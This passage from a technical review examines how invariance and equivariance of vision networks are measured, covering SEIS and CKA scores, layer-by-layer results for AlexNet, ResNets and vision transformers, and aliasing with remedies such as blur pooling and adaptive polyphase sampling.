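To validate S_inv and S_equiv, Lin and colleagues took one layer's responses to handwritten digits and transformed them directly, so they knew what the scores should be. Both scores were close to 1 for unchanged responses and close to 0 for random ones. When they shifted, resized or rotated the responses, S_equiv stayed above 0.85 and S_inv dropped sharply. Using 95% or 99.5% of the variance instead of 99% did not change the pattern of scores in a trained network.

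All of these test transformations keep each channel's content in that channel, but rotating a photograph moves activity from one channel to another. SEIS always pairs a channel with itself, so it can wrongly score this movement as a loss.

Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, confirmed the problem using the rules of steerable networks, whose channels mix in a known way when the input rotates. SEIS correctly indicated that information was preserved when only the grid rotated, but indicated that it was lost when the channels mixed. A low S_equiv under rotation therefore does not show that a layer has lost information, because the layer may only have moved it to other channels.

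### Comparing similarities between images

Schlesinger and colleagues propose a measure of their own, CKALE, that requires no guess about how features move between positions or channels. It uses centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how similar the images are to one another before and after the transformation. For n images, let K be the table of products f(xᵢ)·f(xⱼ) for all pairs, and K′ the same table for the transformed images. After centring both tables, so that every row and column averages zero, the score is

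CKA = Σ KᵢⱼK′ᵢⱼ / √( Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ K′ᵢⱼ² ).

CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables. If M_g is an orthogonal map, such as one that reorders the entries of a feature vector or rotates the vector, all the dot products stay the same and CKA is 1. With the two edge filters, for example, swapping the entries turns (1,0) into (0,1) and (0,1) into (1,0), but the dot product of the two vectors is still 0.

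A score below 1 rules out exact equivariance with an orthogonal M_g. A score of 1 does not prove equivariance or distinguish it from invariance, since both leave the table unchanged.

Schlesinger and colleagues also derived a more permissive test from information theory. Normalized mutual information is 1 only if the original and transformed features determine each other exactly, by any rule whatsoever. They ran every possible 4 by 4 image with two pixel values, 65,536 in all, through two simple filters. A Laplacian filter, which is symmetric under quarter turns, scored 1 for every quarter turn. A Sobel filter, which detects edges in one direction, scored 0.195 at 90° and 1 at 180°, because a half turn only reverses the sign of its response. (A ReLU would remove the negative responses, and this information with them.)

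This test does not work on real layers because nearly every image there has a unique feature vector, so even randomly paired features appear to determine each other. Even with the tiny images, when the researchers shuffled the pairs for the Laplacian filter, the features still shared 14.4 bits of information at full precision, compared with 0.8 bits after coarse rounding.

CKA avoids this problem but is limited to simpler rules, so a low CKA score doesn't prove that information has been lost. When Schlesinger and colleagues relabelled a filter's outputs without losing any information, CKA dropped from 1 to 0.04, while the information-based score stayed at 1.

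CKA also barely responds to aliasing. In one experiment the researchers used a network with a known M_g, so they could compute its equivariance error directly.

| Treatment of the responses | Equivariance error | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 0.134 | 0.9994 |
| Coarser grid, no blurring | 0.217 | 0.9995 |
| Coarser grid, blurred first | 0.153 | 0.9989 |

Sampling the responses more coarsely raised the error by 62%, and blurring them first removed most of that increase. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) was highest for the version with the largest error. Shuffled pairs scored only about 0.07, so CKA detected that the features were related. But CKA compares the similarities between images, and aliasing leaves those almost intact while changing every feature a little.

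### A test on point clouds

Schlesinger and colleagues also compared CKALE with a version of LEE on point clouds, which are sets of points rather than grids of pixels. One network was exactly equivariant to rotation by construction. In both columns, lower values should mean more equivariance.

| Network | LEE version | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Equivariant by construction | 0.9999 | 0.0000 |
| Ordinary, trained on rotated copies | 0.3702 | 0.0087 |
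| Ordinary, trained without them | 0.6413 | 0.0425 |
| Ordinary, untrained | 0.2518 | 0.4601 |

The equivariant network ranked last on LEE, and the untrained network ranked first. The equivariant network came last because its features rotate with the input, whereas the LEE calculation assumed that they should stay still. A vector that turns at the same rate as the input moves by its own length for each radian of rotation. This version of LEE divides the features' speed of change by their length, so the result should be 1, and the measured value was almost exactly that.

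The untrained network scored well because its features hardly depended on the input. Its sensitivity to the input was more than 700 times lower than that of the other networks. Nearly constant features change little under rotation, but they also change little between different objects.

The result does not discredit the original LEE study. Gruver and colleagues divide by the number of outputs rather than the length of the features, so the numbers are not comparable. They also mainly measured the class probabilities of trained classifiers, for which the correct M_g is known to be the identity, and an accurate classifier cannot have a constant output. LEE is risky in hidden layers, where the correct M_g is usually unknown.

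### Blur, borders and unequal transformations

Interpolation changes the image before it reaches the network. To estimate the effect, Schlesinger and colleagues applied CKA directly to the pixels of original and rotated digits. On a 29 by 29 grid, 1 − CKA was exactly zero for quarter turns and about 0.0001 for angles in between. The value was about three times as large for the features of an equivariant layer, and both values disappeared on finer grids. Errors elsewhere in the experiment reached 0.51, so interpolation could not explain them. But CKA is barely sensitive to interpolation, so a distance or a correlation could have a much higher baseline.

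Rotating or shifting an image can leave much of the frame empty. A 45° turn empties 17% of a square frame, and a 60-pixel shift of a 224-pixel image empties 27%. Enlargement leaves no gaps, but a factor of 1.8 pushes 69% of the picture out of the frame. Filling gaps with black creates sharp new edges, and first-layer filters respond to them. Gruver and colleagues instead fill the gaps with a mirror image of the picture, and Quiroga does the same when shrinking pictures. This avoids most of the artificial edges but can duplicate parts of objects. In their HOG tests, Lenc and Vedaldi predicted a 5 by 5 block of features from a 9 by 9 block, so the prediction could use content from outside the smaller block.

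The sizes of the transformations also need to match. A change of size by a factor s moves a pixel at distance r from the centre by r|s − 1|. This matches the distance for a rotation by θ, 2r sin(θ/2), at every pixel if

|s − 1| = 2 sin(θ/2).

Measured by how far pixels move, enlarging a picture 1.8 times is equivalent to rotating it by 47°. Quiroga shrinks pictures to no less than half their size, which is equivalent to a 29° rotation, but rotates them by angles from the whole circle. If rotation has the higher normalized variance in such a test, this may be partly because the rotations were larger. Lin and colleagues tested trained networks with a combination of rotations of up to 15°, size changes of up to 10% and small shifts. A 15° rotation moves pixels 2.6 times as far as a 10% enlargement, and a single score for the combination cannot separate the effects of rotation, scaling and shifts.

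### What a sound protocol needs

A sound protocol first specifies what should stay the same (the label, a channel or a whole feature vector) and whether responses may move. For class probabilities, M_g is the identity, and a distance or LEE is suitable. For hidden layers under rotation, the measure must allow responses to move between channels, so a fitted M_g or CKA is better suited. A normalized variance or a distance can then be used to check whether the features are also invariant.

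The test images need as much care as the measure. For rotation, researchers can cover everything outside a central disc with the same grey in every image, including the upright ones. A disc rotates onto itself, so there are no empty corners to fill. Quarter turns then show the effect of rotation without interpolation, and other angles show how much interpolation adds. Shifts should include fractions of a pixel, because whole-pixel shifts alone can hide aliasing. Results for rotation and scaling are easiest to compare as curves plotted against the distance pixels move, because an average over a range depends on where the range ends.

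Each score also needs reference values from the same layer. Pairs of different photographs show how much the features would change if the network treated the transformed copy as a new picture, and they expose features that are nearly constant. Applying the same measure to the pixels shows the effect of blur and filling. The code should also be run on an untrained network and on one that is equivariant by construction. If the untrained network scores better than the equivariant one, as it did in the LEE test on point clouds, the measure is unsuitable for that layer.

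## How does invariance change from early to late layers?

In convolutional networks, early layers are mostly equivariant and later layers are more invariant, though mainly to transformations that occur in the training images. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, nearly all channels are invariant to resizing and left-right flips, but only about a fifth are invariant to a quarter turn. Residual networks, a newer type of convolutional network, show a similar change with depth. Vision transformers start out less equivariant than convolutional networks, but the difference is gone at the output if the networks are equally accurate.

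### AlexNet's channels

Lenc and Vedaldi counted the invariant channels in AlexNet's five convolutional layers, Conv1 to Conv5. They treated a channel as invariant if its responses needed almost no correction from the other channels when the picture was transformed, even if those responses moved with the picture.

| Layer | Resizing | Quarter turn | Left-right flip | Upside-down flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
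| Conv1 | 99% | 44% | 54% | 55% |
| Conv2 | 27% | 11% | 51% | 18% |
| Conv3 | 77% | 31% | 62% | 34% |
| Conv4 | 98% | 26% | 89% | 32% |
| Conv5 | 98% | 22% | 99.6% | 18% |

For left-right flips, the share climbs to 255 of 256 channels. Mirrored scenes are common in photographs, and data augmentation adds more of them. The share falls from Conv3 onwards for sideways and upside-down scenes, which are rare in ImageNet.

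Even for resizing, the rise is interrupted at Conv2, where all four shares drop. Lenc and Vedaldi suggest pooling as the reason, since the pooling step after a layer may not be invariant even if every channel in the layer is. This could well happen with resizing, because AlexNet pools in 3 by 3 windows with a stride of two, and two responses that share a window can end up in different windows when the picture changes size.

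Pooling can't explain the drop for flips and quarter turns, though. It reduces a 55 by 55 grid to 27 by 27, and a flip or quarter turn of the larger grid maps every pooling window exactly onto another. Yet the share falls from 55% to 18% for upside-down flips and from 44% to 11% for quarter turns. All four shares also rise from Conv2 to Conv3, even though there is a pooling step between those layers too.

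The drop in invariance to flips and rotations after the first layer is more likely due to the shape of the features. A round spot looks the same after any rotation, and a horizontal line looks the same after a left-right or upside-down flip. The second layer combines spots and lines into corners, curves and textures, fewer of which are symmetric. For a second-layer channel to be invariant to the upside-down flip, its filter needs equal weights at mirrored positions. If the flip swaps two first-layer channels, the weights for those two channels must also match.

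### Invariant channels and changing labels

Lenc and Vedaldi write that AlexNet has learned to be invariant to left-right flips and resizing, so that fitting a map M_g does no better than leaving the features unchanged. Their error rates support this for flips but not for resizing. The next table gives the share of photographs for which the network's top prediction is wrong, which is 43% for unaltered photographs.

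| Layer with the fitted map | Resized | Quarter turn | Left-right flip | Upside-down flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 75% | 44% | 75% |
| Conv1 | 45% | 44% | 43% | 43% |
| Conv2 | 48% | 46% | 45% | 46% |
| Conv3 | 49% | 47% | 45% | 46% |
| Conv4 | 49% | 49% | 44% | 48% |
| Conv5 | 50% | 53% | 44% | 51% |

Resizing raises the error from 43% to 61%, so the network's labels are not invariant to resizing, although 98% of the channels in Conv5 are. A fitted map at Conv1 brings the error down to 45%.

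The two results are compatible because the channel count ignores where the responses are. In a resized picture of a car, a wheel may excite the same Conv5 channel as before, but about two positions away on the 13 by 13 grid. After one more pooling step, the fully connected layers apply separate weights to each position, so they can give a different label.

Lenc and Vedaldi describe the resizing as "by half" in the text, but their tables give a factor of 2^(−1/2), or 0.71. Both would be right if "half" refers to the area, since scaling the sides by 0.71 halves the area. This resizing moves each pixel as far as a 17° rotation would. The quarter turn moves each pixel 4.8 times as far, so the two columns don't compare resizing and rotation on equal terms.

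Invariance also differs between kinds of object, which average error rates don't show. In *Studying Invariances of Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Bunne, Rahmann and Wolf (2018) applied increasingly strong transformations to ImageNet photographs, one class at a time. The outputs of AlexNet and a residual network stayed stable up to a threshold that depended on the class and the transformation. Rotation usually reduced the predicted probability of the correct class sharply, but it made no difference for oranges, and the probability recovered at 180° for objects with mirror symmetry.

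### What a fitted map can restore

Rotating images by 90° lowers AlexNet's accuracy by 32 percentage points. A linear map applied at Conv1 restores 31 of those points, but one applied at Conv5 restores only 22.

The first layer has edge filters in many orientations, so a rotated edge still excites some channel, and M_g only needs to redirect the response. A channel in Conv5 might respond to an upright dog's face, but if no channel responds to a sideways one, the rotated picture produces no response to redirect. Lenc and Vedaldi similarly suggest that deeper layers hold more specialized information, and that a perfect correction may be impossible for transformations absent from the network's training data. The fit could also be the cause, because M_g combines only nearby responses.

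In the 2018 journal version of their paper, Lenc and Vedaldi repeated the test on two later convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The early layers of both were again easy to correct. The fully connected layers of AlexNet and VGG-16 were harder to correct than their convolutional layers. ResNet-50 remained equivariant at greater depth, probably because it keeps its features in a spatial grid almost to the last layer.

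Lenc and Vedaldi also tried moving the grid of responses back into place without mixing the channels. If this works as well as the full map, which does mix them, the channels must already be invariant. For left-right flips, the gap between the two methods closed gradually with depth. For resizing, moving the grid worked fairly well in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet and VGG-16. They think this could help explain the success of object detectors that cut regions of different sizes out of that layer and resample them to a common size.

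In the early layers, moving the responses on the grid without changing their channels made the network considerably worse, and Lenc and Vedaldi call these layers "anti-invariant". Suppose we flip a photograph of a house. A roof edge that rose to the right now falls to the right, so it excites a different channel. Moving the responses back to their original side of the grid does not change the channel. The later layers then receive a house in its original position with all its sloping edges tilted the wrong way, which matches neither the houses nor the mirrored houses they have learned to recognize.

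### Residual networks

In 2026, Lin and colleagues again measured the change with depth, using the SEIS scores for equivariance (how much information is preserved) and invariance (how much information stays at the same positions). They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network in which each block of layers adds its input to its output, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They tested it with the small rotations and size changes mentioned earlier, combined with shifts of up to 5% of the picture.

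The equivariance score was about 0.95 in the early layers and fell with depth, while the invariance score rose from about 0.11 to about 0.34. Both scores settled within the first ten of 200 passes over the training images. Residual networks with 50 and 101 layers showed the same trends.

The invariance score could rise with depth partly because the grids get smaller. The score includes the cosine between two lists of weights. For two unrelated lists of d numbers, the absolute value of the cosine averages about √(2/(πd)) by chance, which is 0.20 for 16 numbers and 0.06 for 196. A ResNet-18 for pictures of this size usually ends in a 4 by 4 grid, which has 16 positions. With an average correlation of 0.45, unrelated weights would give an invariance score of about 0.09 there. The measured score is 0.34, so most of the deepest layer's score is probably not due to chance.

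SEIS may also overstate the fall in equivariance, because it counts responses that move to another channel as lost. Rotations of 15° probably move fewer responses between channels than quarter turns would, but Lin and colleagues don't separate the responses that moved from those that were actually lost.

### The effect of training on transformed pictures

Lin and colleagues then trained ResNet-18 with and without data augmentation, using the same kinds of transformation as in the test. In the deepest layer, augmentation raised both the invariance score, from about 0.28 to 0.41, and the equivariance score, from about 0.45 to 0.62, although one could expect a trade-off between them.

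The baseline of 0.28 is lower than the 0.34 reported in the first experiment for what seems to be the same network with the same training settings. Lin and colleagues do not explain the difference, which could come from a separate training run, different test pictures or some augmentation in the first experiment. Augmentation appears to raise invariance by 0.13, but the gain would be only 0.07 if measured from the higher baseline.

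*Measuring Learned Equivariance* reports an effect in the same direction using a different measure, CKA. Schlesinger and colleagues found that augmentation usually made ordinary networks' features more consistent under transformations, both in image recognition and in other tasks.

Adding rotated pictures does not necessarily change every layer, however. Bruintjes and colleagues trained a seven-layer convolutional network on handwritten digits, without the classes 0, 1, 6 and 8. They left these out because some digits look similar after a rotation, such as an 8 after a half turn. They compared three versions of the task:

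- The digits were upright.
- The digits had random quarter turns, and the label was the digit.
- The digits had random quarter turns, and the label gave both the digit and its rotation.

The three networks had similar rotation scores until the late layers. In all of them, equivariance decreased with depth up to the global average pooling, which averages each channel over all positions. It rose again at the end in the two networks trained on rotated digits. The early layers seem to have needed little special training for rotated digits, since even upright digits contain strokes in many directions and so require edge filters in many orientations.

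In the early and middle layers, the equivariance score was much higher than the invariance score. Rotating a digit therefore mostly moved the response to another channel, as expected if the network had learned rotated copies of its filters. Searching for the best match inflates the equivariance score, but the effect should be smaller here than in large networks because each layer has only 20 channels.

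For shifts, augmentation changed more of the network. Bruintjes and colleagues trained their 44-layer residual network with different augmentations and tested it with diagonal shifts of 1 to 16 pixels. Random crops and RandAugment, which applies a random mix of image changes, both increased translation equivariance from the middle layers onwards. Left-right flips had no clear effect. CutMix, which pastes a piece of one photograph into another, lowered equivariance in the middle layers.

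For shifts, unlike rotations, the equivariance scores matched the invariance scores. The network had not learned separate channels for different positions, which were unnecessary because a convolution already applies every filter at every position.

Bruintjes and colleagues widened another residual network by multiplying its number of channels by up to eight. The inner layers of the wider versions were less equivariant to shifts, but all versions were about equally invariant at the end. A narrow network may have less room for features that work only at some positions.

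### Networks that label every pixel

Invariance does not have to keep growing towards the output. A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, so it has to recover positional information that a classifier can discard. Its encoder resembles a classifier, and its decoder turns the encoder's features back into a full-size map.

Lin and colleagues found that equivariance fell and invariance rose through the encoder, as usual. In a simple decoder that works only from the encoder's last features, equivariance kept falling. In a U-Net, where skip connections pass features from early encoder layers directly to the decoder, equivariance first fell and then recovered. The skip connections probably restore precise positional information that the deeper encoder layers have lost.

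The training task also had a surprising effect on the encoder. Lin and colleagues trained one network to classify pictures, another to segment them and a third to do both. At the end of the encoder, the network trained on both tasks had the highest scores for equivariance (0.54) and invariance (0.22). The network trained only to classify scored lowest on both. Lin and colleagues suggest that global average pooling removes the penalty for responses in the wrong place. If pooling provides the invariance to position, the layers before it don't need to provide it.

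### Convolutional networks and transformers

Gruver and colleagues found no significant difference in equivariance between convolutional networks and vision transformers of the same accuracy, and many transformers were more equivariant than many convolutional networks. They also compared MLP-Mixers, which split the image into patches like a transformer but combine them with fixed learned weights instead of attention. Bruintjes and colleagues, however, found that the inner layers of a transformer and a Mixer were less equivariant than those of convolutional networks.

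The two studies measured different things:

| | Study of 410 models (2022) | Study of six models (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Where | class probabilities at the output | feature grids of inner layers, and the last layers |
| Shifts | infinitely small | 1 to 32 whole pixels, diagonally |
| Rotations | infinitely small | 90°, 180° and 270° |
| Score | Lie derivative | correlation of feature grids |

Which layer is measured seems to explain most of the disagreement. In the study by Bruintjes and colleagues, the transformer had low rotation scores in its inner layers but the highest final score of all six models. The two convolutional networks with the highest inner scores, ResNeXt-101 and Inception-v3, had the lowest final scores. So the two studies roughly agree about rotation at the output.

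A network's output can stay the same even when its inner features change. Suppose a layer produces the numbers (5, 1) for a picture and (5, 3) after the picture is shifted. If the next layer gives the first number a weight of one and the second a weight of zero, its output is 5 both times, so the shift causes a measurable change only in the earlier layer.

The size of the shifts matters less at the output, where Gruver and colleagues found similar trends with shifts of up to 10 pixels. But in inner layers, whole-pixel shifts may put transformers at a disadvantage. With the usual patches of 16 by 16 pixels, only two of the 32 tested shifts, those by 16 and 32 pixels, move the picture by a whole number of patches. In a convolutional layer whose positions are four pixels apart, eight of the shifts move it by a whole number of positions.

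Gruver and colleagues split the error by layer and also found that cutting the image into patches, the first step, contributed the most error in transformers and Mixers. The remaining error was spread evenly over the later layers. In convolutional networks, much of the error came from nonlinearities such as the ReLU and from layers that reduce the size of the grid. For ResNet-50, each layer's share was almost the same for shifts, rotation and scaling. Gruver and colleagues take this as a sign that aliasing is the main cause of the error for all three, at least when the transformations are tiny.

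SEIS scores also show the difference in the early layers. Lin and colleagues used the same small transformations as before to test networks trained on ImageNet.

| Network | Equivariance score, from first to last layers | Invariance score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 (convolutional) | 0.94, falling to 0.51 | 0.14 at the end |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 0.44, rising to 0.59, then 0.47 | 0.03 to 0.06 throughout |
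| Mixer-B/16 (MLP-Mixer) | 0.36, rising to about 0.60 | 0.03, rising to 0.12, then about 0.09 |

At the start of the network, ViT-B/16's equivariance score is half that of ResNet-101, but at the end it is almost the same. The invariance scores are harder to compare because the chance level depends on the size of the grid. Unrelated weights would give a score of about 0.03 for ViT-B/16, which has 196 patches, and about 0.06 for the 7 by 7 grid at the end of ResNet-101. The grid may therefore explain some of the difference between ResNet-101's 0.14 and ViT-B/16's 0.05, although ResNet-101 is still further above its chance level.

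Transformers receive a code for each patch's position, because attention alone doesn't depend on the order of the patches. When these codes were removed, shuffled or randomized in a trained transformer, its average equivariance score fell from 0.56 to between 0.45 and 0.47. Lin and colleagues, who ran the experiment, conclude that position codes make features more consistent under transformations. But they did not retrain the network, so the score may have fallen only because the network works poorly on kinds of input it wasn't trained on.

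Transformers can also learn strong rotation invariance if the task requires it. Gruver and colleagues took a transformer pretrained on a large collection of ordinary photographs and trained it further on handwritten digits rotated by arbitrary angles. Its error was 1.14%, compared with 0.68% to 2.28% for six networks with built-in rotation equivariance or invariance. The pretraining gave the transformer some advantage in this comparison.

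### Equivariance and accuracy

Bruintjes and colleagues also asked whether more equivariant networks are more accurate on ImageNet. For shifts, they found that equivariance correlated somewhat with accuracy in the early and middle layers and almost perfectly at the final layer. For rotation, they found little correlation before global pooling.

With only six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, and the researchers calculated correlations for two transformations and several parts of each network. The models also differ in size, design and training, any of which could affect both equivariance and accuracy.

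The larger study, by Gruver and colleagues, confirms the correlation for shifts, but only at the output. Across its 410 models, more accurate networks had a clearly lower translation error, and the trend also held for rotation. Some of this may reflect confidence, since a network that gives the right class a probability of 0.99 has little room for that probability to change under a small shift. The correlation also does not establish that equivariance causes accuracy. In individual comparisons, larger models, more training data and better training methods reduced the equivariance error, and these usually improve accuracy too.

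### Self-supervised models since 2023

Many current vision models, including Meta's DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, learn without labels. These two are vision transformers that learn to produce matching features for altered versions of the same picture. The alterations include random crops resized to a common size, left-right flips and changes of colour and sharpness. They don't include rotations, so one would expect the features to change less when an image is shifted or resized than when it is rotated.

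Measurements on DINOv2 agree with this for shifts. *What DINO saw* (2026) trained a linear classifier on DINOv2's features to segment upright pictures. The paper then transformed the pictures, computed their features, moved the grid of features back and applied the same classifier. The score is the average overlap between predicted and true regions.

| Transformation | DINOv2 | Version without position codes |
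|---|---|---|
| None | 0.762 | 0.757 |
| Shift with wrap-around | 0.760 | 0.757 |
| Upside-down flip | 0.476 | 0.482 |
| Quarter turn | 0.456 | 0.436 |

A shift made almost no difference, even though the wrap-around moves one edge of the picture to the opposite side. A quarter turn lowered the score by 40%. The version without position codes did no better, so the position codes probably don't make rotation difficult. The test does not show that the features have lost the information. As in AlexNet's first layer, the responses may have moved to other channels, where a classifier trained on upright pictures cannot use them.

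*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) compares whole-image features instead of grids. In every model tested, the cosine similarity between the features of the original and rotated images fell as the rotation angle increased. It fell most steeply in DINOv2 and stayed higher in SigLIP, which learns from captioned images, and in the vision part of the language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

The decline is probably reliable, but the ranking of the models is less so, because cosine similarity also depends on the average level of a model's features. The researchers also used different kinds of features, averaging over all patches for Qwen but using a single summary vector for DINOv2.

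*Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) reports layer-by-layer results for DINOv2, DINOv3, the caption-trained model CLIP and a transformer trained with labels. Mental rotation tests ask whether two pictures show the same object from different angles. To be useful for this task, a layer must preserve the object's shape in enough detail to compare the two views.

For photo-realistic scenes and the easier block figures, the early and middle layers of all the models did consistently well. Most models except DINOv3 then lost the necessary information towards the final layers. For freely rotated block figures, only layers 18 and 19 of the largest DINOv3 model tested still contained useful information. These tests are harder than tests that rotate a flat picture, because turning a solid object in depth reveals new surfaces. A layer can also fail them because it has discarded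 fine detail, without having become invariant to rotation.

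## Why are convolutional networks only partly invariant to translation?

Convolution is equivariant to translation, meaning that features shift with the picture. To make them invariant, a later step has to discard position, either by global pooling or through weights that the network learns from objects in many places. Coarse sampling and image borders also make the equivariance inexact. In tests of networks from the 2010s, a one-pixel shift changed the predicted label for between 5% and 30% of photographs. Newer designs remove nearly all of this error when the shifted picture wraps around at its edges, but less of it for the shifts that a moving camera produces.

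### From equivariance to invariance

If every layer had a stride of one and the picture had no borders, shifting the picture would move each channel's responses without changing them, so their sum over all positions would stay the same. A network that ends in global average pooling uses only these sums, so it would be exactly invariant. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, point out that this holds for any picture, however unlike the training set. They trained a network without strides on CIFAR-10, and shifting a picture never changed the label it predicted. Its accuracy was about 80%, similar to that of a version with strides.

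This approach requires too much computation for large photographs. According to Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, it takes 4 times the usual computation in the second block of a typical network, rising to 256 times in the fifth.

Older networks such as AlexNet pass their last grid of responses to fully connected layers instead of pooling it globally. If a unit in these layers has equal weights for all positions of a channel, its output depends only on the channel's total response, not on where the responses occur. The design doesn't force these weights to be equal, so such a network has to learn invariance from examples.

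### Aliasing

A layer with a stride of two keeps only every second response. In a channel with positions numbered 0 to 7, for example, it might keep the even ones. If the only nonzero response is a 1 at position 2, the layer keeps it. If the picture then shifts by one place, the response moves to position 3 and the layer discards it. Global pooling cannot correct this, because the sum is 1 for the original picture and 0 for the shifted one.

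Blurring the channel before sampling spreads the response over neighbouring positions. The table uses a blur with weights (1,2,1)/4. In the last column, the next layer subtracts 0.3 from each blurred sample and applies a ReLU.

| Response at | Samples | Sum | Samples after blur | Sum | Sum after the next ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 2 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Position 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

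After the blur, the samples add up to 0.5 in both cases.

Any row of responses is a sum of waves of different lengths. According to the sampling theorem, the samples determine the whole row if every wave is longer than twice the stride, or four positions for a stride of two. Shorter waves appear in the samples as longer waves that were not in the row, which is called aliasing. A single isolated response contains waves of all lengths, so it violates the condition.

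Azulay and Weiss prove that when the condition holds, the sum of the samples does not depend on where the sampling grid lies. The blur in the table does not fully meet the condition, because it removes the wave that alternates from one position to the next but only weakens the other short waves. At this stride, however, only the alternating wave can make the sum depend on the grid's position.

The last column shows why blurring is not enough in a network. The two sets of blurred samples have the same sum but different peaks, and the ReLU acts on each sample separately, so it keeps part of the 0.5 but removes both values of 0.25. A ReLU also creates short waves, because cutting off the lower half of a smooth wave leaves sharp corners. A layer can therefore satisfy the sampling theorem before its ReLU and violate it afterwards.

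These errors accumulate over the layers. In InceptionResNetV2, a large convolutional network, the strides multiply to 60. The final grid therefore moves exactly with the picture only if the picture shifts by a multiple of 60 pixels both horizontally and vertically, which is true of one shift in 3,600.

### How often a one-pixel shift changes the label

Azulay and Weiss measured how much this matters by testing six pretrained networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In the first test, they cropped a square from each photograph and shifted the crop diagonally by one pixel. In the second, they shrank the photograph to about 100 pixels, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel. In the third, they did the same but replaced the black with a smooth continuation of the photograph. In the fourth, they left the small photograph in place and enlarged it by one pixel.

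The table shows how often the top label changed for five of the networks in the first two tests. Keras and PyTorch are software libraries that supply separately trained versions of the same designs.

| Network | Cut moved by one pixel | Small copy moved by one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Keras | 5% | 11% |
| VGG-16, PyTorch | 6% | 18% |
| ResNet-50, Keras | 14% | 29% |
| ResNet-50, PyTorch | 6% | 20% |
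| DenseNet-121, PyTorch | 7% | 19% |

Some of these changes could come from near ties between two labels. But the probability of the top class also changed, by 3 to 9 percentage points on average. The two versions of ResNet-50 differ by more than a factor of two in the first test, so architecture alone does not determine how sensitive a network is.

The label changed much more often when the copy was smaller. When the copy nearly filled the frame, moving or enlarging it by one pixel changed the label about 10% of the time. With a 100-pixel copy, these one-pixel changes altered the label about 30% of the time in the more modern networks.

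Azulay and Weiss attribute this partial invariance to how people take photographs. They marked the eyes in ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers and found that nearly all the pictures were centred close-ups of the face. A network can label such pictures correctly even if it is invariant only to small movements of a large, central face. Data augmentation adds shifted crops, but these come from the same close-ups.

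To test this idea, they used ResNet-50 features to measure how closely each test photograph resembled its ten nearest training photographs. For the most typical photographs, a one-pixel shift almost never changed the label. For the least typical, it changed the label nearly 30% of the time, even though the test used the same kind of crop as training. Unusual photographs also tend to get less confident predictions, which flip more easily. Confidence did predict the failures, but apparently less well than similarity to the training set.

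An experiment on CIFAR-10 also supports their claim that augmentation helps mainly near the training images. Training on small, randomly placed copies of the images made a network more stable on small copies, and training on enlarged crops made it more stable on enlarged ones, but neither benefit carried over well to the other sizes.

### Blurring before sampling

Zhang separates max-pooling into two steps, taking the maximum at every position and then keeping every second result. Only the second step causes aliasing. For example, the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 gives 0, 1, 0, 1 when pooled in pairs, but 1, 1, 1, 1 after a shift by one place. Adding a blur between the two steps makes the results much closer, with 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 before the shift and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 after it. The same blur works for convolutions with a stride.

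Zhang retrained several networks on ImageNet with a blur filter whose weights are (1,4,6,4,1)/16 in each direction. Consistency is the share of photographs to which a network gives the same label at two random shifts.

| Network | Consistency, original | Consistency, blurred | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.2% | 82.5% | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 85.1% | 88.3% | 69.7% | 71.4% |
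| ResNet-50 | 89.2% | 91.3% | 76.2% | 77.0% |
| ResNet-101 | 89.8% | 91.7% | 77.4% | 77.9% |

The blur made ResNet-50 more consistent than doubling its layers did, and it did not lower accuracy in any of these networks. In short clips made from a single photograph, it also made the label change between frames 22% less often under shifts and 17% less often under both slight rotation and slight resizing. This agrees with Gruver and colleagues' view that aliasing causes much of the error under all three transformations.

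Still, the improvement is partial, as expected if the ReLU undoes some of the blur's effect. When Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks, moving a small copy of an image by one pixel still changed the label about 15% of the time. Even with ordinary crops, the label changed up to 20% of the time for the least typical photographs.

### Choosing the sampling grid

Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, avoid the problem without blurring. A stride of two allows four sampling grids, because the layer could keep the even or odd rows and the even or odd columns. A one-pixel shift moves the responses from one grid to another, but the set of four stays the same. Their method, adaptive polyphase sampling, keeps whichever grid has the largest sum of squared responses.

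In the earlier example, this rule keeps the even positions when the response is at position 2 and the odd positions when it is at position 3. It therefore keeps the response in both cases, and the next ReLU receives the same values, possibly shifted by one position. Global average pooling at the end then removes any remaining shift.

With circular shifts, where pixels that leave on one side return on the other, ResNet-18 reached the following results on ImageNet.

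| Sampling | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.4% | 64.9% |
| Blurred, 5 by 5 filter | 87.9% | 66.9% |
| Adaptive | 100% | 67.1% |

The adaptive networks are fully consistent even before training because of their design, and they remain so on unfamiliar pictures. When Chaman and Dokmanić turned the CIFAR-10 test pictures upside down, consistency fell from 97.8% to 84.9% in a network trained on shifted pictures and from 98.2% to 89.2% in one that uses blurring, but stayed at 100% with adaptive sampling. All of these networks labelled fewer than half of the upside-down pictures correctly, so the adaptive network often gave the same wrong label at every position.

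Later work generalized the rule for choosing a grid. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) replaces the sum of squares with a learned score. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) extends the method to networks that compute with complex numbers. Its proof requires only that a grid's score stay the same when the grid's contents shift.

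### Alias-free networks and vision transformers

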